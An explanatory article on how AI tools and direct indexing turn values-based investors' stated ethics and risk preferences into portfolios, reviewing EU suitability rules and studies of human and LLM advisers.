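# AI-built portfolios for values-based investors: how client preferences are misread and what the rules require

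## How a client's stated values become a portfolio

Values-based investing means choosing investments by ethical, religious or political criteria as well as by risk and return. For example, a Quaker might refuse to own arms makers, a Muslim might avoid lenders that charge interest, a conservative might sell shares in companies that campaign for progressive causes, and an environmentalist might own no oil producers. Until recently, most such investors had to buy a fund and accept its manager's judgement of what was acceptable, because only the rich could afford a portfolio chosen share by share for them. Software has made such portfolios cheaper. A client can now describe their ethics and appetite for risk in ordinary words, and a program turns the description into a list of holdings for that client. The program may contain a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots,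 which is trained on text and can interpret requests and write answers.

A hypothetical client is 45, has $200,000 to invest for 20 years, and types, "No weapons, nothing that wrecks the climate, and I don't want big losses." A friend would understand this well enough, but the client hasn't named any companies, set any thresholds or said how large a big loss is. The software needs all of these details before it can buy any shares.

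### What investors are trying to do

People bring three quite different aims to this kind of investing, and often the same words would express any of them.

Many clients want to avoid complicity in wrongdoing. The simplest and most common practice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Money and Finance*, is to exclude companies that seem ethically problematic, usually on the grounds that it is wrong to invest in someone else's wrongdoing. The entry describes several possible reasons: profiting from wrongdoing may be wrong in itself, the investment may help cause the harm, or owning the shares may express approval of it. Critics answer that hardly any investment is wholly clean, that someone who buys shares on an exchange pays another investor and not the company, and that a group of ethical investors is very unlikely to move the share price enough to matter.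 Defenders can ask what would happen if everyone refused to invest, though that position has problems of its own, according to the entry. The dispute matters less for building a portfolio than it might seem, because clients who want to avoid complicity usually want to do so whether or not it affects the company.

Other investors want to change how companies behave. They may press managers to adopt better policies, or seek out firms that develop cleaner technology. Pressing managers generally means owning shares, since shareholders vote at company meetings. A rule that bars every oil producer therefore suits a client who wants no part in oil, but prevents a client who wants to vote against an oil company's board from doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these more active practices also carry greater financial risk, which may be why they are less common.

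Other investors have financial motives, which don't require an ethical conviction. Some want to limit financial risk, so they avoid companies that they expect regulation, lawsuits or a warming climate to hurt. Others assume that companies with better social records will also earn better returns.

Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2023), in *Four Facts About ESG Beliefs and Investor Portfolios*, asked a large panel of retail investors about their motives and matched the answers to their actual portfolios. Of those who replied, 45% saw no reason to invest in environmental, social and governance (ESG) assets, 25% gave mainly ethical reasons, 22% wanted a hedge against climate risk and 7% expected higher returns. The 2025 journal version, with data to late 2023, reports a nearly identical split of 48%, 24%, 22% and 6%. "Ethical reasons" could mean a wish to avoid owning objectionable companies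 or a wish to change them, so the figures don't show how many investors had each aim. Some of those who saw no reason to invest in ESG may hold religious or conservative criteria that ESG funds ignore, and others want ethics left out altogether. A service that adds a green slant by default gets these clients' wishes wrong, as does one that sells shares in arms makers to a pacifist.

Giglio and colleagues also found that only investors who expected ESG investments to beat the market held meaningful amounts of them, even when their main motive was ethics or hedging. So a client who states a value has not yet said how much return they would give up for it.

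### Screens, tilts, ratings and accounts

An exclusion screen bars companies with a stated kind or amount of involvement in an activity, such as those that earn more than 5% of their revenue from weapons. A tilt doesn't bar any companies, but holds more of those that score well on a criterion and less of those that score badly. If an arms maker accounts for 2% of a share index, a client who invests $200,000 in line with the index holds $4,000 of that company. A tilt might cut the holding to $2,000, while a screen removes it and spreads the $4,000 over the remaining companies. Because the client wrote "no" and "nothing", a tilt would not meet the request.

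A tilt is often based on an ESG rating, a provider's score of a company on environmental, social and governance matters. Because the rating combines all three, an arms maker with modest emissions and an independent board can score well, and a tilt towards high ratings could increase the client's holding in it. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that investors differ widely, and are in some cases confused, about ESG's financial relevance and ethical meaning.

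A pooled fund can't apply screens or tilts for one client, because everyone in it owns the same companies. With direct indexing, the client owns the index's shares individually, so the manager can remove or reweight companies for that account alone. In InvestmentNews' *Why direct indexing stopped being optional*, Ken Lassner of Northern Trust, a large provider of the service, gives the example of an executive who already holds too much of their employer's stock. The manager can leave out that company or its whole industry, and can exclude arms makers in the same way.

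Direct indexing is now a large business. The MMI (2026), an American industry body for managed accounts, and the research firm Cerulli put it at $1,155 billion at the end of 2025. Not all of that money follows anyone's values, however, because much of the attraction is tax. When a share falls, the manager can sell it, set the loss against the client's taxable gains and buy something similar. FTSE Russell's *Direct indexing is becoming a core capability for wealth managers* (2026) reports a survey of 400 American advisers who already had some familiarity with the method. Tax efficiency came top of the benefits they saw, although 82% also thought that direct indexing allowed a degree of personalisation that ordinary funds do not. (FTSE Russell sells indexes, and has an interest in the answer.)

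A robo-adviser automatically recommends or manages a portfolio based on a client's answers. *Agentic AI* (2026) dates the first commercial ones to 2008–2012 in the United States, with firms such as Betterment and Wealthfront. These firms settled on short, fixed questionnaires, partly because supervisors can audit a standard form and check it against the firm's stated method. The service then matched the client's profile to a mix of low-cost exchange-traded funds, as Klass and Perelman (2018) describe, monitored the account, and traded it back to the intended mix when it drifted. The firms presented this as neutral financial theory at a low price, but some scholars cited in *Agentic AI* argued that the automation and default settings were turning clients into passive investors.

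That design made it hard to use a sentence like the hypothetical client's. A form doesn't record a client's views on weapons if it has no question about them, and a service that deals only in funds cannot sell a single company's shares. An LLM can accept the sentence as typed, and direct indexing lets a manager act on it company by company.

Estimates of how many investors use AI vary widely with who is surveyed. The AMF (2025), France's financial markets regulator, found that 11% of French adults use AI as a source of information before investing, while 42% turn to a bank or an adviser. It also found that among people who own investment products, 8% frequently use AI to guide or change their investments, 33% do so occasionally and 59% never do. *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, a July 2026 survey by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that four in five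 less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, but it covered only people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying them. The French survey is a better guide to the general public, though it dates from autumn 2025 and the AMF expects use to rise sharply.

### From the sentence to the holdings

FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, published a *Report on Digital Investment Advice* in 2016, reprinted by Hedge Fund Alpha, that lists what digital advice tools do. The list covers customer profiling, asset allocation, portfolio selection, trading, rebalancing and tax work. A values-based portfolio needs a seventh step in the middle of the process, in which someone writes the ethical rules and decides which companies break them.

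| Step | What it must settle for the invented client | In an older robo-adviser | What an LLM may now do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question the client | What "weapons" and "wrecks the climate" cover | A fixed questionnaire | Hold a conversation and follow up vague answers |
| Set the risk level | How big a "big loss" is, and what loss the client could afford | A formula that scores the answers | Estimate a risk profile from the conversation |
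| Write the rules | Which activities to bar, and above what share of revenue | A choice among ready-made portfolios | Draft screens and tilts from the client's words |
| Classify companies | Whether, say, an aircraft maker with a missile division counts as "weapons" | Nothing: the funds' own rules decide | Read company documents and sort companies |
| Set weights | How much of the $200,000 goes into each remaining share | A fixed mix of funds for each profile | Prepare the settings for a program that calculates weights |
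| Test | Whether the draft holdings fit the sentence, and how far they might fall | Backtests of a standard method | Compare each holding with the client's words |
| Monitor | Whether a company, or the client's mind, has changed | Automatic rebalancing to the target mix | Scan news and filings, and ask the client again |

Researchers have built or tested LLM versions of several steps. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) describes an LLM adviser that works from a list of preferences to collect, such as type of industry and acceptable risk. After each answer, it checks the conversation against the list and keeps asking questions until every item appears to be covered. This is freer than a form, but the list still limits what the adviser asks about. If weapons aren't on it, the client may have to raise the subject unprompted.

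On risk, *LLM-based Personalized Portfolio Recommender* (2025) describes a design in which the LLM condenses the conversation into a short series of numbers that steer the allocation, so it matters what information those numbers reflect. Advisers distinguish risk tolerance, the loss a client is willing to bear, from risk capacity, the loss they can afford. The client's statement "I don't want big losses" expresses tolerance, while their age, savings and 20-year horizon affect capacity. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that LLMs acting as advisers relied mainly on the tolerance clients reported and made little use of other information about them.

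At a later stage, an LLM can prepare the settings for an optimiser, a program that searches for the best portfolio weights within given limits. *FinSkillBench* (2026) includes 40 tasks of this kind for AI agents. The limits may apply to sectors, the size of any one holding, the number of companies, or tracking error (the standard deviation of the difference between the portfolio's return and its benchmark's). Together, they can produce a portfolio very different from the one the optimiser would produce without them. The agent must also report which limits its portfolio meets, and a wrong report scores zero however good the weights are. This scoring seems right, because a client who reads "contains no weapons" will rarely check several hundred companies.

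Firms already use AI for some of this. Chief Investment Officer's *AI Already Informs Indexing, Portfolio Management* names Noonum, Canvas and Alphathena as companies where it assists with direct indexing, portfolio management and rebalancing. The American brokerage Public has a tool, Generated Assets, that builds a share index from a typed prompt. In InvestmentNews' *Direct indexing emerges as must-have tool for tax management, ESG investing*, the Cerulli analyst Tom O'Shea had pictured an adviser at a console, entering the client's preferences on tax, ESG and tilts. A typed prompt removes the adviser, who might have asked what the client meant.

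Fixed formulas produced the same portfolio each time a client gave the same firm the same answers, but recommendations varied between firms. FINRA compared what seven robo-advisers recommended for one young worker and found that the proportion in growth assets (mostly company shares) ranged from 60% to 90%, as Firstlinks reported. On a $200,000 portfolio, that is a range of $120,000 to $180,000. With an LLM, the answer can also vary from one run to the next. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) put an identical prompt through the same process five times and found that the recommended share of equities had a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, or $13,000 on the same $200,000 portfolio.

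### When a portfolio is wrong for its owner

Preference mis-specification is a gap between what the client wants and the instructions the system acts on. It can begin with the first question. FINRA's *Investor Alert* on automated tools warns that their questions may be ambiguous or too general, or may steer people into the tool's preset options. Suppose the invented client ticks a form's single box for "sustainable investing". The system tilts the portfolio towards high ESG ratings, and an arms maker stays in the account. Nobody has lied and the software has worked as instructed, but the instructions did not match what the client wanted.

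A bad market forecast is a different kind of failure. If the account holds no arms makers, no heavy polluters and no more risk than the client knowingly accepted, it is the right portfolio for the client even if it loses money when the market drops. The account with the arms maker might gain 12% in a year and reach $224,000, perhaps because arms shares did well, but it would still be the wrong portfolio for this client.

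Fraud also differs from misreading a client, because it requires deceit. A firm that advertises a weapons-free account but knowingly keeps arms makers in it has understood what the client wants and deceived them about what they own.

*One Size Fits None* points out that advice can match a client's stated preference and still be unsuitable. Suitability is the legal requirement that advice fit the client's circumstances, objectives and preferences. For example, a client who claims to be relaxed about losses but needs the money for a house next spring should not get a portfolio entirely of shares.

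Performance figures are a poor guide to whether a portfolio reflects the client's values, and people are probably less likely to check when the balance is rising. To find a mismatch, someone has to show the client the actual holdings and ask whether they are what the client meant.

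## Asking clients what they value

Preference elicitation means using a questionnaire, interview or conversation to find out what a client wants. It comes first, so its mistakes carry through to every later step.

A fixed form is easy to audit, but it leaves out any value its author didn't think to ask about. In an open conversation, clients can raise religious or political objections unprompted, and the adviser can ask what a vague answer means. But a conversation also gives the adviser more influence over the answer. *Shaping the Compass?*, by Brühl, Radetzky and Stolper, describes earlier research on more than 7,000 meetings at a German savings bank, where clients of male advisers reported a higher risk tolerance than similar clients of female advisers. The advisers probably projected their own preferences onto clients without realizing it. Something similar could happen with ethical questions,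 and an LLM may have ESG leanings of its own.

Questions also differ in detail. A client can answer "Would you like us to consider sustainable products?" in a few seconds, but a pacifist, a climate campaigner and someone hoping for higher returns could all say yes. "Would you own an aircraft maker that earns a tenth of its revenue from missiles?" distinguishes them, but it takes longer to answer, and some clients will have no opinion.

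A client can rank their values, putting climate above weapons, for example, but a ranking doesn't show how much they would give up for either. A trade-off question tests this by putting a dollar figure on the choice: "Leaving out these companies would add $300 a year in fees. Do you still want to?" Some clients will find the question offensive because they would not own an arms maker at any price. That answer is still useful because it calls for an exclusion screen rather than a tilt.

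### The European Union's three options

European Union law contains the most developed example of a detailed form. Since August 2022, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1253* (2021) has required firms that give investment advice or manage portfolios to take account of clients' "sustainability preferences". This is the legal term for a client's choice of whether, and how far, to hold investments with defined sustainability features. The client can choose one or more of three kinds, or none:

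- Taxonomy-aligned investments. The EU Taxonomy is an official list of economic activities that contribute substantially to one of six environmental goals without significantly harming the others. In plain words, the firm asks, "How much of your money, at least, should go into activities on the EU's green list?"
- Sustainable investments under the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR). This is a broader category, because it includes social goals as well as environmental ones. The plain question is, "How much, at least, should go into businesses that do some environmental or social good and no serious harm?"
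- Investments that consider principal adverse impacts, meaning the main kinds of damage that companies do. The European Commission's rules cover harm to the climate and the environment, the treatment of employees, human rights, corruption and bribery. Here the firm asks, "Which kinds of damage should your investments take into account, and how would you want to see that they do?"

None of these options fits the hypothetical client's request for "no weapons" well. If the client asks for at least 20% in Taxonomy-aligned investments, at least $40,000 of the $200,000 goes into green activities, but the rest could still include an arms maker. The adverse-impact option comes closer because the official indicators include involvement in controversial weapons. But that term covers only landmines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons, so the indicator doesn't apply to a company that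 makes ordinary missiles. A product can also "consider" a harm without excluding the companies that cause it.

The definition does not obviously cover a religious objection to interest or a conservative's objection to corporate activism. A firm that wants to serve these clients has to ask them additional questions.

Under the same regulation, advisers should ask about the client's financial aims, time horizon and circumstances before asking about sustainability. This order makes it harder to use a green label to sell an unsuitable product. If no product matches what the client asked for, the client may change the preference. The change is supposed to come from the client, and the firm must record the decision and the reasons. The consultancy iason (2026) reports that ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, has since worked with national regulators to review practice at 245 firms.

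The questions will probably change soon. In November 2026, the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to revise the SFDR and create three product categories called Sustainable, Transition and ESG Basics, according to Investment Week's *‘Clear categorisation system’ hailed as EU agrees on provisional SFDR changes* (2026). The consultancy Projective Group, commenting on the earlier proposal, expected the definition of "sustainable investment" to disappear. If it does, firms would need to reword at least one of the three options they give clients, but they probably wouldn't have a new duty to ask.

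### Did detailed questions put clients off?

Brühl, Radetzky and Stolper studied what happened when a mid-sized German savings bank switched from a general question about sustainability to detailed ones. Their data cover 18,250 advisory meetings between July 2020 and August 2023, involving 12,355 clients and 164 advisers. The bank had started asking about sustainability two years before the law required it, with one question about whether clients wanted sustainable products considered. In August 2022 it added the EU's categories, and asked clients who said yes which kind they wanted and whether they wanted to set a minimum share.

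Clients stated a sustainability preference in 9.6% of meetings before the change and 5.9% afterwards. Of the roughly 409 who stated one under the new rules, 64.7% didn't specify a type, 26.8% chose adverse impacts, 6.0% chose SFDR investments and 2.5% chose Taxonomy-aligned ones. Of the same group, 91.8% declined to set a minimum share, so clients set one in only about one meeting in 200.

The detailed questions may have put people off, or interest may have been falling anyway. In the early months, up to 23% of clients asked for sustainable investments, but the share then dropped sharply and settled at a much lower level. That early peak raises the average for the whole first period. Brühl and colleagues test only the difference between the two periods' averages, without a comparison bank, so a decline that began well before August 2022 could produce the same two averages. Comparing the months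 just before and after the change, or comparing banks that changed their questions at different times, would be more informative.

It is also unclear how the new questions could have had this effect, since clients saw the detailed ones only after saying yes to the general one. Perhaps advisers learned that a yes meant a longer meeting and a shorter list of products, and began asking the general question less warmly. The fall was steepest among private banking clients, from 10.3% to 2.6%, but the data don't show why. I think the drop from 9.6% to 5.9% is weak evidence about question design.

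The figures of 64.7% and 91.8% are more reliable because they don't depend on a comparison over time, but they don't show that these clients were indifferent to the details. Banking associations told ESMA that clients struggle to tell the three categories apart, and other respondents said that people think in terms of climate action or human rights, not "Taxonomy alignment". Banks have an interest in shorter questionnaires, but their complaint is plausible. The savings bank's questions were detailed and technical, so its experience can't show how clients would respond to detailed questions in everyday language.

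The form also did little to identify clients who don't want sustainable products. Fewer than 0.5% explicitly rejected them in either period, while 93.7% answered "no specific preference" under the new rules. That answer could come from someone who wants ethics left out entirely, someone who has never thought about it, or someone whose religious objections the bank didn't ask about.

### What clients say, buy and pay for

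Some clients may have a preference but not state it. For *Sustainability preference elicitation under MiFID II*, Kölbel and Weder (2024) surveyed six wealth managers in Switzerland and Liechtenstein with more than 40,000 clients under the EU rules. On average across the firms, 4.9% of clients stated a sustainability preference, but 40.2% held at least some sustainable investments. At one firm the figures were 2% and 82%.

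Kölbel and Weder consider three explanations. True interest might be about 5%, though they doubt it, given what the same clients own and what academic surveys find. Clients might be keeping their options open, since stating a preference usually limits them to sustainable products and staying silent doesn't. Or the design of the choice might matter, because clients have to opt in, and at many firms opting in commits all of their money. The survey can't separate these explanations, and six firms are not a representative sample.

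A client's holdings can also misrepresent their values. At the German savings bank, a third of the funds that advisers recommended to clients who had stated no sustainability preference were green. A client who bought one may have been following the adviser's suggestion. Software that infers a client's ethics from their existing account could therefore be measuring the bank's sales habits instead of the client's convictions.

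After the rules changed, the green share of the savings bank's fund recommendations to clients who had asked for sustainable investments rose from 57% to 82%. But these clients followed advice less often than before, and they were no more likely than other clients to follow recommendations when a larger share of those were green.

Another way to measure how much a value matters to investors is to see how much they would pay for it, but the answers can be strange. In *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2022) asked 196 experienced Dutch investors to choose between two funds for a €1,000 investment. The funds had the same past return and risk, but one saved carbon dioxide. They varied the fees over seven choices to find how much extra each investor would pay for the sustainable fund. To make the choices count, they invested real money for ten participants picked at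 random.

Half of the investors saw a version of the fund that saved 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the other half saw one that saved 5 tonnes. The first group would pay an average of €42.49 extra, and the second €48.78. The saving was ten times larger, but the second group would pay only about 15% more, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly all of the investors could recall the exact saving afterwards, so they had not overlooked it. When the researchers varied past returns instead, the amounts rose almost in proportion, from €12.82 for an advantage of half a percentage point to €121.22 for five points. Experience made little difference. A group of 118 dedicated impact investors, who invest specifically to do good, offered €48.38 for the smaller carbon saving and €49.64 for the larger one.

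Investors distinguished slightly more between the funds when they saw them side by side, offering €31.09 for the fund that saved 0.5 tonnes and €40.07 for the one that saved 5. But in another group, where the 0.5-tonne fund was the better of the two, investors offered €36.89 for it, so the amount they offered depended on which other fund they were shown.

Heeb and colleagues conclude that people pay mainly for the good feeling of choosing the sustainable option, and they keep that conclusion in the published version of *Do Investors Care About Impact?* (2023). They also discuss two experiments, by Bonnefon and colleagues and by Brodback and colleagues, in which people did pay more for greater impact. Both experiments expressed impact as money given to charity, which is easier to compare with a fee than tonnes of greenhouse gas are.

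An adviser should therefore be careful with answers about price. The Dutch investors' average of €45.67 per €1,000 equals more than $9,000 on the invented client's $200,000, and the adviser should not assume that the client would pay that much. It is safer to show two complete portfolios side by side, with the yearly cost of each in dollars, and let the client choose.

Clients may also overestimate how much a green investment reduces emissions. Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2025), in *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing*, found that the median retail investor expects a €10,000 green investment to offset 10% of an average person's carbon footprint. The median academic expert put it at 2%, and the experts' most common answer was zero. If the experts are right, a green investment still suits a client who wants to avoid complicity, but one who wants to reduce emissions might prefer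 to spend the money another way. The adviser therefore needs to know which the client wants.

### How well human advisers do

Human advisers set a lower standard than one might expect. For *Do advisors respond to investors' preferences?* (2024), Cauthorn, Eckert and colleagues trained 97 people to pose as clients and collected usable reports from 414 consultations in Germany in 2023. Each mystery shopper claimed to have inherited €20,000 and wanted moderate risk. Their sustainability preferences closely followed the EU's definitions, so these preferences were clearer than most real clients' would be.

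On average, 87% of the products advisers recommended matched the shopper's risk preference, but only 46% matched their sustainability preference. *Do Sustainable Private Investors Get What They ask For?*, a conference abstract by Eckert, Cauthorn and colleagues on the same consultations, reports that 22% of advisers never asked about sustainability, although the law required it. In those cases the shoppers raised the subject themselves, but this didn't lead to better recommendations. The 2° Investing Initiative's *Webinar* describes an earlier campaign of 253 visits across six EU countries in 2022, which also found very low compliance.

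In 78% of the 219 cases that Cauthorn and colleagues could check, the adviser wrote down the shopper's sustainability preference incorrectly. Errors were more common at banks that mainly sold one asset manager's products, and recording the conversation had no detectable effect on the error rate. Advisers who wrote down the wrong preference tended to recommend products that matched it. The researchers suspect that some advisers changed the preference to suit the products they had available, though they can't prove intent.

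This matters for anyone checking an automated service. An auditor who compared the recommended products with the recorded preferences would have missed the error in many of these cases, because catching it required knowing what the client had said. Software can at least keep the client's exact words. But a firm with few suitable products has the same temptation to distort the record whether a person or a program asks the questions.

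### An LLM asks the questions

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* compares an LLM with a human at this task. The researchers recruited 64 people from a university and got usable data from 60. Each participant read a short description of an imaginary investor and answered questions as that investor. One investor wanted growth and liked healthcare, another wanted steady dividends, and the third took risks on undervalued companies. Each investor had three preferences for the adviser to discover. A typical conversation with the LLM took about five minutes.

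The LLM identified 70% of the preferences on average, while a financial expert working from the same instructions identified 85%, though the expert's figure is based on only nine conversations. Both identified 78% for the growth investor. For the dividend investor, the LLM identified 82% and the expert 89%. For the risk-taker, the LLM identified 53%, about as good as guessing, and the expert 89%.

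Part of the trouble came from the participants, some of whom confused growth shares with value shares. Others gave conflicting answers. One wanted companies that sell non-essential consumer goods but also wanted shares that don't rise and fall with the economy, although sales of such goods do. The invented client could also give conflicting answers, for instance by refusing all heavy polluters and then asking for a fund full of airlines. A good adviser would point out the conflict and ask which preference mattered more. The LLM sometimes recorded a preference that the participant had never expressed.

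In the second stage, participants discussed four companies with the LLM and ranked them as investments for their imaginary investor. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's, using a correlation that runs from 1 for identical rankings through 0 for unrelated ones to −1 for reversed ones. Participants scored 0.11 when the LLM had no information about the investor and 0.31 when it had the preferences from the first stage. In the latter group, participants scored 0.48 if the LLM had captured more than half of the preferences correctly, but −0.23 if it had not, which was worse than having no information about the investor.

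Participants rated the adviser that knew their preferences about the same as the one that didn't on nearly every measure, including whether it understood their needs.

A separate group tried two advisers with different personalities. The extroverted one was warm and upbeat, and tended to pass over a company's serious drawbacks. The conscientious one was more cautious. Users of the extroverted adviser ranked the companies less well, scoring 0.12 against 0.26 for users of the conscientious one, but they were more willing to use their adviser again (5.5 out of 7, against 4.9). The researchers don't report a significance test for the gap in ranking quality, so the finding that people preferred the worse adviser is only suggestive.

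The experiment, run in late 2024, used Llama-3.1 8B, which was a small model even then, so 70% is a poor guide to what current models can do. Participants were also playing imaginary investors, none of whom had ethical preferences. The users' failure to notice bad advice is harder to dismiss, because it depends less on the model than on what clients know, and it means that a satisfaction score is not evidence that a service has understood its clients.

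### Five questions for the invented client

A client who writes "No weapons, nothing that wrecks the climate" won't want to answer forty questions about it. A question is worth asking if the adviser can't guess the answer and the answer would change the holdings. A question about cluster bombs meets neither condition, since almost everyone who writes "no weapons" objects to them and few large companies make them. It is more useful to ask about an aircraft maker with a missile division. Suppose the company makes up 1% of the index, or $2,000 of the client's money, and half of the people who write "no weapons" would want it excluded. A system that guesses will be wrong half of the time.

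These five questions would probably settle the most, with made-up figures where they need them:

1. "Do you object to all weapons, including those for your own country's armed forces and guns for hunting?" A pacifist will say yes, and the large defence contractors go along with the gun makers. Someone who objects only to guns in private hands will keep the defence contractors.
2. "An aircraft maker earns a tenth of its revenue from missiles. Would you own it?" If not, the limit on weapons revenue has to be below 10%, and the adviser can ask about a company at 2%. If the client would own it, the rule can apply only to companies for which weapons are a larger part of the business.
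3. "Which companies do you think wreck the climate: those that produce coal, oil and gas, or also those that burn a lot of it, such as airlines and cement makers?" If producers make up 4% of the index and heavy users another 5%, the first answer moves $8,000 and the second moves $18,000.
4. "A power company burns coal today, but is closing its coal plants and building wind farms. Would you want to own it, perhaps to vote for faster change?" A no means judging companies by their present emissions. A yes means that their plans count too, and someone will have to check whether the plans are credible. It may also reveal that the client wants influence, which a blanket exclusion would take away.
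5. "Here are two portfolios. The one without these companies costs $200 a year more, and in some years its return could differ from the market's by several thousand dollars. Which would you choose?" A client who picks the stricter portfolio without hesitation wants screens. If the client hesitates, the adviser can ask which companies they would let back in first, and use a tilt for those. Whether the client can afford the difference is a matter for the risk questions.

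The adviser should then name a few companies that the client's answers would exclude and a few that they would keep, and ask whether the client agrees. The client is much more likely to spot a mistake in a list of familiar names than in a statement that the portfolio reflects their values. The firm should keep the client's original sentence and answers word for word so that a later reviewer can compare the holdings with them.

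All five questions concern weapons and climate because those are what the client mentioned. The client may also object to gambling, abortion or lending at interest but not have thought of it while typing. One open question at the end, "Is there anything else you would be unhappy to find in your account?", gives them a chance to say so.

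## Working out how much risk the client should take

The hypothetical client's sentence ends with "and I don't want big losses." The software has to turn those words into numbers, the most important of which is the percentage of the portfolio held in equities (company shares). Most of the rest usually goes into bonds, which are loans to governments and companies. Equities have tended to earn more than bonds over long periods but fall much further in bad years, so this percentage largely determines how fast the portfolio can grow and how much it could lose.

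### From four answers to one percentage

The percentage of the portfolio to hold in equities depends on the client's risk tolerance, their risk capacity, how long they can leave the money invested (the horizon) and what the money is for (the goal). A simple way to combine these is to treat tolerance and capacity as upper limits on equities, and the goal as a lower limit.

Suppose a client has $200,000 to invest, and the adviser assumes that in a severe downturn shares fall 40% and bonds hold their value. Every ten percentage points in shares then puts $8,000 at risk. If the client is willing to lose $40,000, their tolerance allows 50% in shares. If they could lose $60,000 before having to change their plans, their capacity allows 75%. The lower limit applies, so the client should hold no more than 50% in shares.

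The horizon mainly affects the client's capacity for loss. With 20 years to go, a 45-year-old can wait for prices to recover and can add savings from their pay. If the same client needed $180,000 for a house in two years, they could afford to lose only $20,000, and the limit would drop to 25%. A long horizon doesn't make shares safe, though, because the market could fall in the nineteenth year. It also doesn't help a client who panics and sells at the bottom, so the adviser also needs to know the client's tolerance for risk.

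The goal determines how much growth the client needs. Turning $200,000 into $500,000 in 20 years takes a return of about 4.7% a year, while reaching $800,000 takes about 7.2%. If the second target requires more equities than the client can tolerate, they can save more, wait longer or settle for less. A questionnaire that adds up points can hide this conflict. A high score for youth or income can cancel out a low score for tolerance, leaving the client with a medium-risk portfolio they never agreed to.

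Many robo-advisers use goals-based investing, which splits a client's money by purpose and gives each goal its own mix of investments. A client saving for both retirement and a child's education could therefore have a different correct equity share for each. The invented client hasn't said what the money is for, so the software can't work out a lower limit.

### What counts as a big loss

Agliata and Hasso (2026), in *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, asked AI models to choose among three portfolios, with 30%, 60% and 90% in shares and the rest in bonds. They also gave each imaginary client $200,000. The table applies the 40% fall in shares to these portfolios and adds the worst past loss they stated for each.

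| Share in equities | Loss if shares fall 40% and bonds are flat | What remains | Gain needed to recover | Worst past loss stated to the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $24,000 | $176,000 | 14% | 16%, or $32,000 |
| 60% | $48,000 | $152,000 | 32% | 34%, or $68,000 |
| 90% | $72,000 | $128,000 | 56% | 50%, or $100,000 |

The losses in the last column are larger than those in the second because shares have at times fallen by more than 40%, and bonds can fall too. A client who agrees to a $48,000 loss should know that they could lose more.

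A client who says "I don't want big losses" hasn't ruled out any of the three portfolios. If a big loss means more than $20,000, even the 30% portfolio is too risky, but if it means more than $75,000, the 90% portfolio passes the 40% test. The client also hasn't said over what period the losses matter. Some clients never want to open a statement and see a large drop, while others would accept a bad year or two as long as the money was there in 20 years.

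The client might also be thinking of a single company going bankrupt. Spreading the money over more companies reduces that risk and doesn't require putting less into shares overall.

Too much caution is also expensive. Agliata and Hasso gave the models expected yearly returns of 5.5%, 7% and 9% for the three portfolios, before a 0.5% fee. After the fee, $200,000 would grow in 20 years to about $531,000, $705,000 or $1,022,000. All three portfolios would reach $500,000, but only the 90% portfolio would reach the $800,000 target. These returns aren't guaranteed, but they show how much the client may give up if a program treats their five words as a request for the safest option.

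An adviser can learn more by asking about dollars than by asking whether the client is a cautious or a balanced investor. It is easier to answer "If your $200,000 fell to $152,000 and nobody could tell you when it would recover, would you sell?" But people don't always know how they would react, so if the client owned shares during the last big fall, what they did then is probably better evidence.

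### One client, three models

Agliata and Hasso, of Bond University in Australia, tested whether AI models would give the same client the same advice. In May 2026 they ran the test on OpenAI's GPT 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Each imaginary client had nine characteristics: stated risk tolerance, horizon, goal, income, age, family situation, type of job, gender and ethnicity. These can be combined in 17,496 ways, from which they drew 1,000 clients. One was a self-employed man of 28 who earned $300,000, described his risk tolerance as aggressive and wanted a house deposit in five years.

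The audit ran each profile through each model five times, producing 15,000 recommendations. The prompt listed the portfolios' equity shares, returns and past losses, and required the model to pick exactly one. It also barred the model from refusing or suggesting that the client seek other advice.

Each model was fairly consistent across repeated runs. Gemini gave all five copies of a profile the same recommendation 91.5% of the time, ChatGPT 89.2% and Claude 83.0%. No model recommended the 30% portfolio on one run and the 90% portfolio on another for the same client.

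This looks steadier than in *AI Financial Advice*, where the recommended equity share varied between runs of the same prompt. Part of the difference probably comes from how the recommendations are measured. A model might recommend 57% equities one day and 63% the next, but if it can choose only among 30%, 60% and 90%, it will probably pick 60% both times.

The models agreed with each other much less often. The three models' most frequent recommendations all matched for only 72.9% of the profiles. ChatGPT and Gemini agreed on 94.2%, but Claude agreed with ChatGPT on 74.4% and with Gemini on 77.2%. Most of the disagreement arose because Claude often recommended the 60% portfolio where the others recommended the 30% one. Claude recommended a riskier portfolio than ChatGPT for 253 profiles and a safer one for three. With $200,000 invested, moving from the 30% portfolio to the 60% one puts another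 $60,000 into shares and adds $24,000 to the loss if shares fall 40%.

A firm that routinely checks its model by repeating the same prompt wouldn't notice this, because the answers would look stable. The firm would have to compare the model's answers with those of other models or, better, with a limit the client has set.

Agliata and Hasso used their results to estimate what each model would advise a single white man of 45 with a salary of $300,000, moderate risk tolerance and 30 years until retirement. The estimated chance that the model would recommend the 90% portfolio was 4% for ChatGPT, 37% for Gemini and 17% for Claude. If the same man had a wife and dependents, the estimates fell to 2%, 20% and 10%. To show how far apart the models could be, Agliata and Hasso chose a client near the boundary between two portfolios, where small differences between models have the largest effect. The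 gap would be smaller for most people, but clients near a boundary are also the ones who most need careful advice.

Stated risk tolerance influenced all three models most, followed by the investment horizon, with income far behind. Even so, these models used the other facts more than those in *One Size Fits None* did, perhaps because the audit's prompts listed every fact in a tidy profile.

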